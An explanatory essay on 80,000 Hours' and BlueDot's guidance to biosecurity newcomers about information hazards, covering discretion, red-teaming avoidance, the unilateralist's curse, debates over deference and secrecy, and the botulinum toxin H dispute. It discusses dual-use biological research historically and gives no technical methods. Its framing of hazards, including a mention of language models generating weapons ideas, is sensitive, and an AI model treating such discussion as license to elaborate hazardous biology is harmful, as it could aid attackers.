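# 80,000 Hours' advice to newcomers on dangerous biological information, and its use as a model for AI

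## What the 80,000 Hours profile tells newcomers

Biosecurity is the work of protecting people from dangerous diseases, including those that escape from a laboratory or that someone spreads on purpose. Some of the knowledge that helps defenders would also help an attacker, so people in the field have to decide how much of it to look for and how much to publish. Newcomers face these decisions early, often in a reading group or a first research project.

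80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers, gave newcomers advice in *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* (2020), a long profile of the problem by Gregory Lewis. Lewis was then acting head of the biosecurity group at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. He linked to the profile in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, dated 1 March 2020. The text on the 80,000 Hours site mentions the World Health Organization's declaration of a pandemic on 11 March, so Lewis or his editors must have finished or revised it after that. 80,000 Hours announced the profile in *The coronavirus crisis and our new review*, when COVID-19 had killed a little over 11,000 people, and gave "learning to maintain discretion" as an example of the career advice in it.

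A global catastrophic biological risk, or GCBR, is a biological event grave enough to threaten humanity's long-term course. Lewis's rough threshold is the death of 10% of the world's population, which he calls the upper limit of all disasters in recorded history. COVID-19 falls below that threshold, and so does antibiotic resistance, even in a worst-case model with 100 million deaths over 35 years. Lewis guesses that the chance of a human-made GCBR this century is around 1% or more, higher than the chance of a natural one. He leans towards thinking that deliberate misuse is more dangerous than accidents, and he bases his advice about information on that judgment.

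### Discretion

Lewis lists four traits that suit a person to this work: discretion, a focus on the largest risks, relevant knowledge and credentials, and US citizenship. He puts discretion first, writing that the ideal norm is basically the opposite of "move fast and break things" because mistakes in this field are easy to make and hard to fix.

Lewis's first reason is that the field is full of information hazards. An information hazard is usually defined, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Lewis includes general heuristics and principles that a bad actor could use to improve their efforts, as well as recipes. People who have tried to use disease as a weapon have often been surprisingly incompetent, and he wants them to remain so. On this reading, an essay about why earlier attackers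 failed could be hazardous even if it contained no biology.

Lewis wants people to recognise when information could be dangerous and then use discretion, weighing the risks and benefits of wider disclosure impartially and setting aside their own interest in publishing a good paper or being known for clever ideas. The weighing can favour disclosure, but he rules out one person making the decision alone.

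A footnote covers a related danger, which others call an attention hazard. Showing concern about a threat may lead a bad actor to notice or pursue it. The harm comes from the emphasis, so it can occur even when the information is already public. Lewis cites Japan's wartime weapons programme and al-Qaeda's failed one, but he does not conclude that the warnings that caught their attention were mistakes on balance.

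The other two reasons for discretion have little to do with dangerous knowledge, so someone who follows the advice and keeps quiet may be protecting a working relationship rather than a secret. The first is that biosecurity overlaps with diplomacy, the regulation of science and security policy, so a person usually needs a coalition to get anything done and can blunder into old conflicts. The second is that effective altruists, members of the movement around 80,000 Hours, were newcomers to an established profession. Lewis thought that their entry had gone well so far and that "inapt words or ill-chosen deeds" could undo it. He is also cautious about public campaigning, which he thinks might help or might backfire, and he calls broad coordination with others in the movement critical for it.

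### Care with original research

Besides advising discretion with hazardous information people already have, Lewis discusses how to avoid producing it, in a short passage near the end of the profile headed "Exercise care with original research". He says that reading around the subject is worthwhile but that independent research needs care. In some cases, he says, the best course is "prophylaxis", by which he means avoiding lines of research that are likely to turn up hazards.

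Lewis gives two leading examples of what to avoid. The first is red teaming, which means deliberately looking for ways to cause harm or defeat protections, usually to fix the weaknesses found. The second is working out which changes would make a given pathogen most dangerous. He calls both "plausibly better not done at all, and certainly better not done publicly". He is sure the work shouldn't be done publicly but only inclined to think that nobody should do it, which leaves open that some people might do it in private. He doesn't say here who they would be or what rules they would follow.

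He considers work that favours the defender more reliably beneficial. His examples are better attribution (techniques for tracing who was responsible for an engineered organism), technical and policy work to speed up countermeasures such as vaccines, and more effective surveillance for outbreaks. He also asks engineers and entrepreneurs to make sure the projects they join do not advance biotechnology in ways that make the problem worse.

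Lewis advises deference as well as secrecy. He writes that decisions about what to research are complicated, and that the consensus of the GCBR community is likely to be better than the judgement of "amateurs working outside of it". He adds that having many clever people explore the risks without good direction may do more harm than good. As an alternative, he offers a list of self-contained projects suitable for outsiders, which was "in development" in 2020, and invites those interested to get in touch. 80,000 Hours has since edited the page to remove the Future of Humanity Institute from the centres it recommends, but the page still describes the list as "in development".

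The community whose consensus Lewis had in mind was small. In the earlier copy of the page, he could name only four centres that worked explicitly on GCBRs, and he hoped the field would one day have room for dozens of suitable people. The only way he gives to find out the community's consensus is to ask. His notes also include a different view of expertise, in a long quotation from Claire Zabel, a grantmaker who praises effective altruists for their scepticism of "established methods and expertise" and thinks almost every field needs it. In the same passage, Zabel hopes for people who are comfortable doing a lot of work and not sharing it widely. So Lewis and Zabel ask newcomers to defer about which dangers to explore and what to publish about them, but not to defer to credentialed experts in general.

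The advice permits reading and defensive research. Lewis also did not take it to forbid public discussion of past dangers, since he writes openly about the Soviet weapons programme, contested influenza experiments, and the laboratory reconstruction of horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus. He reports in a footnote that several people "carefully and repeatedly reviewed" the profile for information hazards, and he urges others to take similar care. Fifteen people helped him with discussion or comments, but he notes that they may not agree with everything he wrote, so the profile is one researcher's view and not a statement by the field.

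Lewis also says it is "hard to overstate how uncertain and non-resilient" his career recommendations are, and tells readers to do their own research and talk to others before making big decisions. This warning opens the career section, which includes the passage on original research. In the earlier passage on discretion, he calls caution "essential" without a similar qualification.

The profile proposes no norm for artificial intelligence. Lewis compares AI and biology as problems to work on, judges that AI probably poses the greater overall risk, and mentions that the two raise similar governance problems. The profile mentions information hazards in AI research only once, in a footnote where Carrick Flynn, writing about AI strategy, lists them among the questions that need study.

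### What 80,000 Hours says now

80,000 Hours still hosts Lewis's text as its full report on the subject, but it now sends readers who want a shorter introduction to *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*. The shorter piece keeps the caution in a milder form and drops the instruction to leave decisions to the field's consensus. In it, the organisation warns people entering the field that biosecurity involves information hazards, and says that those who handle the risks must have good judgement. In a closing note, it asks researchers who develop defensive technology to limit the risk from dual-use findings, which can be used for both good and harm.

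One recommendation has shifted further. In 2020 Lewis advised newcomers to avoid research likely to uncover unknown hazards, but 80,000 Hours now lists "horizon scanning" for unrecognised or overlooked biological risks among the ways to contribute. It credits this work with one of the biggest successes in recent biosecurity, the realisation that "mirror life" could be very dangerous. Mirror life would consist of organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024 a group of 38 scientists published a warning against doing so. Horizon scanning is broader than red teaming, since a person can spot a danger without designing an attack. But it is still a search for unknown hazards, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges the problem and says that such work "should be handled carefully".

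The organisation's career guides have moved the same way. An earlier one, *Biorisk research, strategy, and policy*, asked readers assessing their fit whether they could be discreet about sensitive information. Its successor, *Pandemic prevention and biosecurity*, drops the question and does not mention information hazards, but it recommends an introductory biosecurity course run by BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. BlueDot has given its students much more detailed instructions than Lewis did.

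### From advice to working rules

Those instructions come from Chris Bakerlee and Tessa Alexanian's *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, which Will Saunter adapted for BlueDot's course in a version last updated in May 2024. Lewis gave feedback on the document, which links to his profile, and Bakerlee was one of the fifteen people who had helped with the profile. Bakerlee and Alexanian write for people relatively new to biosecurity, in settings such as reading groups. They describe the text as a work in progress and not an official policy, and they concede that caution has downsides. BlueDot adds in its notes to the audio version that reasonable people disagree about how much of the guidance is right.

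Bakerlee and Alexanian adjust the central term to their purpose. For them an information hazard is true information that makes a GCBR more likely if it falls into the wrong hands. This is narrower than Bostrom's definition, because information that could assist only a minor crime would not count. They make six recommendations:

1. Avoid brainstorming new ways to cause harm with biology, including by red teaming.
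2. Where possible, base discussion of threats on well-known historical examples, such as the 1918 influenza or the Soviet weapons programme.
3. Concentrate on broad-spectrum defences, which work against many threats at once and have limited downsides. Examples are systems that detect unfamiliar pathogens and a stronger Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons.
4. Consult others, ideally senior people in the field, before taking significant independent action. Publishing a blog post and launching a hackathon both count.
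5. Intervene kindly if a conversation drifts towards information hazards.
6. Use the available resources, and ask for help.

The first and fourth points restate Lewis's advice, except that the fourth names people for newcomers to contact, whereas Lewis referred them to a community's consensus. Newcomers can contact these people anonymously, and Bakerlee and Alexanian ask them to leave sensitive details out of the message. Bakerlee and Alexanian also mention that Alexanian is not a grantmaker in the field, which may matter to someone seeking funding in it.

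They then list topics that seem safe to talk about, so that beginners can take part with less "fear, uncertainty, and doubt". Experienced colleagues looked over the list and agreed with it. It includes the documented workings of antibiotics, the published papers behind past controversies over risky research, the pathogens on official control lists, and the fact that accidental releases from laboratories are fairly common. For several entries the authors mark where the safe topic ends:

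| Seems safe to discuss | Would be an information hazard |
|---|---|
| An imaginary virus, "SARS-CoV-X", with an extreme death rate and contagiousness | Speculation about the biology that would produce it |
| The fact that some companies selling made-to-order DNA do not screen their orders adequately | A list of the companies that fail to screen |
| The general idea of a biological weapon aimed at particular people | Specific mechanisms that could achieve it |
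| How much language models can currently tell a user about well-known weapons agents | Possibly, information about the models' ability to generate ideas for new weapons |

In each row the general fact is acceptable and the detail that someone could act on is not. This is consistent with Lewis's warning that general principles can be hazardous too, because Bakerlee and Alexanian mainly choose topics that are already well known, which would exclude a general idea that few people have had. They also warn about attention hazards, since repeating something public but obscure can still bring it to the attention of the wrong person.

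The fifth recommendation suggests what to do when a discussion strays toward hazardous information. A participant can interrupt and say that they are uncomfortable, and Bakerlee and Alexanian advise groups to agree at the start that anyone may do this. The participant can also reframe the question around a historical case or the imaginary virus, which often serves the purpose just as well. If an open objection would draw attention to the hazard, it is better to change the subject quietly. The participant can also say nothing at the time and either speak to the person or the course facilitator afterwards or let the matter go. These methods suit conversations that have strayed unintentionally. When two people have considered the risks of some information and still disagree, Bakerlee and Alexanian admit that they have no great general advice beyond the list of safe topics and a plea for patience.

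## Why newcomers are asked to hold back and consult

Lewis had set out much of his reasoning before he wrote the profile, in comments on a forum post titled *Informational hazards and the cost effectiveness of open discussion of catastrophic risks*. The post proposes judging any public statement about such a risk by calculating how much better preparation would improve humanity's chance of survival, then subtracting the added danger from what bad actors learn. It concludes that people should discuss general ideas about risk openly and hold back only technical details. Lewis accepts the calculation but thinks it usually favours holding back general ideas as well, if they are new and potentially dangerous.

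### What a general idea can give an attacker

The post's author argues that an amateur's ideas are rarely worth hiding. If someone without expertise thinks of a danger in a day, specialists have probably thought of it already, and nobody working from Wikipedia is likely to outdo the secret service of a hostile state. Lewis, however, writes that "a typical criminal or terrorist is no mastermind" and may never make a fairly simple connection, but could pick it up from someone who has. He therefore judges whether an idea is new by what a poorly informed bad actor knows. By that test, drawing attention to something obscure in the scientific literature can be a mistake even if every specialist has read it.

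Lewis adds that the general idea can be most of the danger, because seeing that something could be misused may be harder than any of the steps that follow. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) compares a dangerous project to a puzzle. A piece of information is less hazardous when many other pieces are missing, and the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous. The hardest piece might instead be tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists learn at the bench and seldom write down, in which case the idea alone would not take an attacker far. Lewis does not estimate how often the idea is the hard part.

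In the 80,000 Hours profile he also says he expects most of the danger to come at first from highly sophisticated actors, who could probably find simple ideas unaided, and to shift towards less capable ones as the technology becomes easier to use. On that view, discretion about simple ideas protects against only the smaller part of today's risk, which weakens the argument for discretion now. It does more to reduce the later risk, because an idea published now will still be available when weaker groups can act on it.

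In an endnote, Lewis gives two examples of attention hazards, where expressing concern about a danger itself does harm. Shiro Ishii, later the architect of Japan's biological warfare programme, saw Western powers express concern about biological weapons while they were developing the Geneva Protocol, the 1920s treaty against their use. This arguably prompted the programme, whose attacks killed hundreds of thousands of Chinese civilians. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who directed al-Qaeda's unsuccessful attempt to develop biological weapons, wrote that his side had noticed such weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" with frequent public worries about how simple they were to produce.

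Lewis says that even with hindsight, neither case shows that the warnings did more harm than good, since the Geneva Protocol may have reduced the use of chemical and biological weapons in the Second World War. The record is also lopsided, because historians can find a warning that inspired a weapons programme but can't count the programmes that warnings prevented.

### What silence buys

Lewis thinks people should be extra cautious whenever the costs and benefits of publishing are uncertain, because they can still publish later but can't undo publication. A reader replied that silence can be irreversible too. If someone had persuaded the designers of C, an old and widely used programming language, to build in a particular protection, programmers would not now be struggling with so much insecure code. The reader could not immediately think of an equivalent in biotechnology, but defenders who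 hear of a danger late also lose years they could have spent preparing.

Someone less responsible may publish the idea anyway, but Lewis would publish it first only in the rare case where he knew that disclosure was imminent. Bakerlee and Alexanian point out that even obvious ideas can take a long time to occur to other people. Darwin, for example, thought of natural selection about 20 years before Wallace did.

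Bakerlee and Alexanian also estimate how much a delay matters. They imagine a design for a new biological weapon that accounts for 5% of catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years, and that people will be discussing widely in ten years even if nobody mentions it now. Publishing it today would increase the world's exposure from 20 years to 30, or by half. Assuming that risk grows in proportion to exposure, they conclude that early publication could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk of a global biological catastrophe.

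This is right only if the 5% is an absolute probability. Early publication would then raise the design's chance of causing a catastrophe from 5% to 7.5%, and the total risk by about 2.5 percentage points. But their wording describes the 5% as a share of the total risk. Suppose the total risk over 30 years is 2%. The design accounts for 0.1 percentage points of that, early publication raises its part to 0.15, and the total rises to 2.05%. The total has grown by 2.5% in relative terms, but the increase of 0.05 points is a fiftieth of the one they state. Even so, at Lewis's threshold for a GCBR, roughly 800 million deaths, an extra 0.05 points from one blog post comes to 400,000 expected deaths.

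The example leaves out any benefit from the warning. If early publication let defenders cut the yearly danger from the design by a third, 30 years of exposure would carry no more risk than 20 years without the warning. Bakerlee and Alexanian doubt that defenders could often do this, because specific biological weaknesses are hard to fix and the best response is often a broad-spectrum defence that was worth building anyway.

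Lewis favors targeted disclosure because it keeps the benefit of sharing information while avoiding most of the risk. He thinks the people who can reduce a given biological danger are usually few and known: certain academics, parts of government, and some civil society groups. A scientist whose work could be misused may need to hear about it, but Lewis sees little further benefit in explaining the danger in a journal, and less in explaining it to a general audience. So he would at least try telling the relevant people privately first. This requires the person with the concern to know whom to tell, and a newcomer often doesn't.

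Lewis and four co-authors turned these ideas into principles for working scientists. They ask researchers to anticipate hazards before doing the work, consider how much their results would help good and bad actors, and disclose the results in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. They say uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it is worse than overestimating it.

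Lewis and colleagues apply their principles to real disputes, including one over mousepox, a virus related to smallpox. In 2001 an Australian team looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that its altered mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. Critics feared that a similar change could defeat the smallpox vaccine. Some experts thought the team should never have published. Others thought it had done a service by showing that a vaccine alone might not be enough, which encouraged work on drugs. Another group at the same institution argued that the result was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the experiment. If that group was right, the time to decide was before the work began. Lewis and colleagues set a high bar for disclosure in this case because the worst outcome threatened civilisation and the finding provided a large part of the knowledge needed to cause it.

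The influenza dispute began in 2011, when the virologist Ron Fouchier announced that he had made H5N1, a bird flu that is often fatal in people, contagious between laboratory mammals. The project had passed its institutional checks, and people raised the alarm only once the results were known. A US advisory board then recommended against publishing this work and a similar study. The third principle doesn't settle this case, because publishing the mutations would help anyone who wanted to make such a virus but also the people who watch for those mutations in wild birds. Lewis and colleagues suggest counting nature as one of the bad actors, so that secrecy helps nature while openness helps human bad actors. They think secrecy may have done more harm than good in a separate case involving a botulinum toxin.

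### The unilateralist's curse

These arguments are reasons to weigh the harms and benefits carefully, but they don't explain why someone who has done so, and who sincerely favours publishing, should still hold back. Lewis explains this with the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg describe and model in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the action happens more often than it should, because whoever is most optimistic about it decides.

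Bakerlee and Alexanian tell newcomers that even if 24 people discover a hazard and keep it to themselves, the twenty-fifth can still spread it. Suppose that publishing would be harmful, and that each of the 25 has an independent 4% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. The chance that all of them stay silent is 0.96^25, or about 36%. The chance that somebody publishes is therefore about 64%, although each person judges correctly 96% of the time and nobody is reckless or selfish.

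The result depends on the errors being independent. If they are perfectly correlated, perhaps because all 25 rely on the same textbook, either all of them are wrong or none are, and the chance of publication is 4%. For a real group, the chance would fall somewhere between these two cases.

Bostrom and colleagues derive the same effect from errors in people's estimates of an action's value. Each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and a person acts if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the error, each person has about a 16% chance of mistakenly acting. With four such people, the chance that at least one acts is about half. The mathematics resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's worth.

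Vetoes produce the opposite mistake. If disclosure would do good but requires the agreement of all 25 people, and each has an independent 4% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 64% chance that somebody blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues count this as the same curse in reverse, and *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, a 2020 post by Zack M. Davis, takes its title from the point. A newcomer who consults several people and gives up at the first "no" in effect gives each of them a veto.

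Lewis's example of the curse is the horsepox experiment. A team led by the virologist David Evans used synthetic DNA to recreate the virus, which no longer circulates. This raised the worry that someone could do the same with smallpox. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), Evans first discussed the experiment at a World Health Organization meeting in November 2016, two leading journals rejected the paper, and *PLOS One* published it in January 2018. Lewis quotes one editor who explained that the new knowledge would not justify the burden of handling the paper as dual-use research. The rejections did not prevent publication, because the team needed only one journal to accept.

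Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, imagines one scientist in 100 pursuing research that ought to be left alone, and asks whether the horsepox synthesis was such a case. That would require that the work did more harm than good and that other capable scientists held back for that reason. The first condition is in dispute. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, concluded that such experiments would remain technically challenging even after publication, which limits misuse by some kinds of attacker. Gronvall has also written about information hazards with Lewis, so the disagreement is among people who take the problem seriously.

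Experiments provide some evidence that people fall into the unilateralist's curse. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, using economic games with laypeople and scenarios for professionals such as doctors, judges and AI researchers. Participants often imposed an option that looked only slightly better based on their own information, even when others might know more. Reluctance to bear sole responsibility for a bad outcome reduced this tendency when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. Those conditions seem more typical of a small group of specialists than of an open online forum.

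### Who should decide

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" as a remedy. Under it, someone who could act alone for the common good should become less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias toward acting. They describe three models for following the principle.

In the collective deliberation model, people share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This is the most natural approach, but people may still disagree afterwards, and with an information hazard, they may disagree about whether to share the information at all.

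People can apply the meta-rationality model without communicating. A person's choice to publish matters only if nobody else would publish, so they should ask how good the idea looks assuming everyone else has judged it bad. In one version of the model, a lone decision-maker should act on any estimate of value above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations with two people and to 1 with four. Few people could do this calculation for a real decision, and it requires guessing how many others are in the same position.

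The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* proves that, in a simple model, it is generally not rational for altruists to act on their own impressions alone. Always staying silent is not a stable solution either, because if everyone did it, nobody could infer anything from the others' silence. In one solution, people who favour publishing do so only some of the time. The post gives an example with 15 people whose impressions are each right 75% of the time. If they all act on their impressions, a harmful paper gets published about 99% of the time. The rational strategy reduces this to about 43%, but it also suppresses a useful paper about 18% of the time. With a majority vote, each mistake happens less than 2% of the time.

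In the moral deference model, people keep their own opinions but let the group, or someone in it, decide what to do. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". People might follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or act only if they believe that a majority would approve. The last option suits information hazards because people can imagine a vote without disclosing anything. As an example of a new collective procedure, Bostrom and colleagues give the moratorium on recombinant DNA research. American microbiologists agreed to it in 1974, and it held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines the next year. Replying to them, Armstrong (2016) adds that institutions built for problems such as pollution also help with the unilateralist's curse, because long negotiations lead the parties to share what they know.

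Conformity would also have stopped some people who are now admired. Bostrom and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access would probably have objected. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, adds Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, though its author accepts the case for caution with weapons technology. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the successes of people who acted alone may be more memorable than the failures. They also suggest that past societies were so deferential that the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. Their case for conformity is therefore weaker wherever people already defer too much.

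None of the three models requires anyone to obey senior people. Suppose anyone among the 25 who wants to publish must first ask one colleague, who could be another newcomer, and publishes only if the colleague agrees. If the colleague's errors are also independent, the chance of a wrongful publication falls from 64% to at most 4% (25 × 0.04 × 0.04). Bostrom and colleagues make a similar point with a deliberately silly rule, that the tallest person decides. That rule would also lower the chance to 4%, because only one person's error would matter.

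So the curse is a reason to pool judgments, but deferring to experienced people in particular needs another reason. Lewis gives one in his forum comment. He does almost no red teaming himself, and he expects that a non-professional who tried it would produce less benefit and more risk. Outsiders are less likely to know the people who could fix a weakness, may repeat others' work, and have less practice at handling hazardous information. He credits effective altruists with an impressive record of coming up with new ideas, but thinks this makes an accidental discovery more likely.

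The point about contacts holds even if newcomers judge hazards as well as anyone, because a warning does little good until it reaches someone who can act on it. The claim that experienced people judge hazards better is harder to establish, and Lewis supports it with his professional impression rather than data. The horsepox case gives it some support. Evans's laboratory consulted the regulators and sought their approval, but the researchers later reported that the authorities may not have fully appreciated the significance of the work. Consultation fails if the people consulted can't recognise the hazard. A commenter on Davis's post notes a related problem with letting readers vote on posts. When only experts can see a danger, voting works only if those experts also explain their reasoning, which looks much like an attempt at a veto.

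However, the GCBR community of 2020 was small, and even experienced people are likely to share some mistakes when they share colleagues and reading lists. If they always made the same mistakes, a newcomer would be no safer asking ten of them than asking one.

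## Objections to secrecy that rests on deference, and the replies

When experienced people share a mistake, someone outside their circle has to catch it, but outsiders can't check reasoning they aren't shown. Members of the effective altruism movement complained about this before Lewis's profile appeared. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish (2019) write in *Bioinfohazards* that calling "Info hazard!" shuts down discussion, and that nobody can explain why because the reasons might be information hazards too. They take the danger seriously and spend much of the post on how sharing information can cause harm, but they complain that people in the movement rarely count the harm that secrecy does as well.

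One of their examples comes from the early 1970s, before the Asilomar conference. A graduate student told other students about an experiment her laboratory might try with a virus. A scientist named Pollack heard about it and warned her supervisor, Berg, of a danger the laboratory had not fully thought through. If she had been more discreet, the warning might never have come.

### Mistakes that outsiders cannot check

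*How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a culture in which junior people defer to senior ones without understanding their reasons. A biosecurity researcher quoted in the post says that some juniors fixate on a "gospel" of a few approved projects. The researcher was tired of being asked whether they would work on protective equipment or germ-killing ultraviolet light. Two commenters describe something similar in their own careers. One started working on protective equipment "by deference". The other chose ultraviolet light partly because it has little potential for misuse, and suspected that "infohazard vibes" had put them off more useful work.

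The post's author also blames a shortage of people to learn from. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that funded the author's own research, "essentially" controlled all efforts to build the movement's biosecurity community. Its staff were unusually cautious and had too little time to talk for newcomers to learn their reasoning, let alone criticise it. One commenter points out that Bakerlee, listed as a contact in the guidance for newcomers, worked on biosecurity at Open Philanthropy. A newcomer who followed the guidance could therefore be asking the main funder's staff what was safe to discuss.

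Bakerlee and Alexanian reply that the hidden details seldom matter. They say they worked through the arguments about priorities mostly by studying past weapons programmes and controversial experiments, and they would bet that few decisions depend on exactly how a speculative threat would work. A mistake about one threat may not change a plan to build broad-spectrum defences. Some of the debate is also public. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, for example, estimates how much of the risk comes from each source and uses those estimates to rank ways of preventing a catastrophe.

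This reply is more convincing for choices within biosecurity than for the choice between biosecurity and other problems, because that choice depends on how large the worst risks are. Newcomers who accept the reply must also trust two people's judgment that the hidden details wouldn't change a newcomer's mind.

Lewis replied differently in a comment on the post by Crawford and colleagues, arguing that the political and professional reasons for discretion are often, "perhaps usually", the main ones. He also doubted that the movement was missing many good ideas. Despite three degrees and about five years in medicine and public health, he had less experience than most people at the expert meetings he attended, and he sometimes found that others had already published or started work on his ideas. A co-author of the post answered that people at effective altruist gatherings had repeatedly cut off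 conversations about disease, even careful ones, until "infohazard" felt "more like a meme than anything". Both accounts could be accurate, since Lewis was describing specialists and the co-author social events.

The head of biosecurity grantmaking at Effective Giving, another funder, made a point similar to Lewis's in a comment on the 2023 post. The commenter wrote that Effective Giving could be much more open if it dealt with ordinary obstacles such as lack of time and worries about donors. If this is typical, the field could publish much more without settling any argument about hazards.

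### Power and status

Secrecy can also benefit the people who keep the secrets. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a collection of interviews about managing information hazards, Expert 7 says that a small number of people have used concerns about these hazards to gain "a great deal of power and influence". Expert 7 likes most of them, but says they make too many mistakes in the areas Expert 7 can check to deserve that much trust, and that their threat models probably contain severe errors that nobody else can find. Expert 7 also says that secrecy creates "very unhealthy status hierarchies" and demoralises people who lack a detailed picture of the problem they are working on.

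This account comes from one anonymous person, Expert 7, and includes no names or examples. But colleagues do share secrets with Expert 7, who keeps them to be cooperative and is usually unimpressed by them, so the account reflects more than resentment at being left out.

Defenders of secrecy want to keep the circle small because it is hard to know whom to trust. Bakerlee and Alexanian discourage even small, careful groups from red teaming, and mention Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, and Bruce Ivins, the US Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters. But both men had passed their employers' vetting, so these cases are also a reason to doubt the people already inside. Avoiding the unilateralist's curse also does not require the people who award the grants to decide what everyone else may discuss.

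Expert 7's answer is one of 11 that 80,000 Hours published. The organisation chose people it considered trustworthy and established in the field, all at least in mid-career, so the number of experts on each side is weak evidence of how common each view is in the field. The interviews were almost a year old when 80,000 Hours published them.

Experts 3, 5, 7 and 9 favour more openness. Expert 3 found it hard to define the problem at first because colleagues wouldn't describe it. Expert 9 thinks that publicising a weakness is often necessary to get governments to fix it. Most of the others want to judge case by case. Expert 1 would discuss threats publicly but would no longer publish the genetic sequences of new pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Expert 2 wants a safe way for academics to report dangerous findings to the government. Expert 4 says that much of the worry is overblown if few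 bad actors try hard, but has no good numbers on how many do. Experts 6 and 10 decide what to say based on who is listening and what that person could do about it.

Experts 8 and 11 argue for more caution. Expert 8 is irritated by colleagues who find a frightening paper, then write another explaining how to misuse it. Expert 11 worries most about attention hazards, and notes that in the early 1940s even the possibility of an atomic bomb was a closely guarded secret. They would disclose information publicly only when there is no other way to reach the people who need it. The two sides are closer than they sound, since Expert 8 also complains of "unpleasant side effects" from all the caution.

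### Asking outsiders for money and trust

Someone who asks a government to spend a lot of money has to explain why. The 2023 post gives the example of stockpiling powered respirators, which blow filtered air into a mask or hood. At $500 each, enough for 1% of the world's population, or 80 million people, would cost $40 billion. They last about five years, so keeping up the stockpile would cost around $8 billion a year, plus storage. To justify that, advocates would have to show that a pandemic could do irreparable damage and that ordinary protective equipment would not be enough. The author thinks both arguments require a detailed understanding of the threat.

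One of the author's mentors says that advocates who can't disclose their full reasoning make people suspicious, and that this was already causing a backlash. The evidence for a backlash is thin. When a reader asked for examples, Alexanian offered some that she would call suspicion or criticism rather than backlash, including a 2019 article by the biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos. The reader thought Lentzos disagreed mostly about how likely the worst events are, not about secrecy.

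Another commenter recommends using "the least infohazardous justification for a given policy idea". Natural pandemics are reason enough to stockpile basic equipment, and laboratory accidents could justify better equipment, so an advocate seldom needs to mention engineered weapons. This probably works for cheap measures, such as protecting the same 80 million people with $10 reusable masks, which would cost $800 million. It works less well for a $40 billion programme whose supporters mainly fear a deliberate attack, because officials would judge it on a weaker argument than the one that persuaded its supporters. If officials found out, they might well become as suspicious as the mentor fears.

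Sceptics inside the movement are hard to persuade for the same reason. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues that estimates of 1.0% to 3.3% for the risk of an existential biological catastrophe by 2100 are too high. Thorstad asked senior effective altruists, some of them in biosecurity, what exactly the threat was. By his account, they told him that the details were an information hazard and rejected his suggestion to take their concerns to a government health agency or the CIA for an independent assessment.

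Their refusal to tell Thorstad is consistent with targeted disclosure, because a philosopher can't do much to stop an attack. Their refusal to go to an agency is harder to defend that way, because Lewis thinks parts of government should be told about dangers. They may have had good reasons that Thorstad didn't report, or they may already have told someone. But a reader in Thorstad's position can't tell whether a secret argument is strong, and has no obligation to assume it is.

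A local organiser who commented on the 2023 post had the same difficulty with group members, including biologists and engineers, who dismissed biological risk because they had seen no convincing account of it. Another commenter replied that a threat model detailed enough to persuade such people would probably be too hazardous to be worth publishing. On this view, the movement would have to accept losing some good recruits.

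### Botulinum toxin H

The best-documented example of secrecy slowing down defence concerns a botulinum toxin found in a sick baby in California. Botulinum toxin is one of the most poisonous substances known, and the US government stockpiles antitoxin in case of an attack. In October 2013 a team led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health announced that the baby's toxin was the first new type in more than 40 years. They called it type H and reported that the available antitoxins did not neutralise it. At Arnon's request, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the discovery without the genetic sequence that would normally accompany it.

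Arnon also kept the bacterium from the people who could test the defences. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, first asked for it in 2011, according to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014). Officials from several agencies asked again at a meeting in May 2012. That September, one of them wrote that if the "unproductive conversations" continued, he would "simply declare defeat". The CDC received the bacterium in January 2014. Arnon also refused to give the sequence to other botulism researchers. One of them, Andreas Rummel, said even part of it would have improved diagnosis around the world. Another, Eric Johnson, wrote to the journal that other laboratories could not evaluate the discovery without access to the material.

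The department had told reporters that it withheld the sequence at the request of federal agencies, but it retracted that claim in April 2014. Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, wrote on behalf of the US health department that the government had neither recommended withholding the sequence nor seen the manuscripts. The journal's editors said they had expected Arnon to share his data with reputable scientists. One of their reviewers had proposed waiting a year or two, until countermeasures existed, and then publishing everything.

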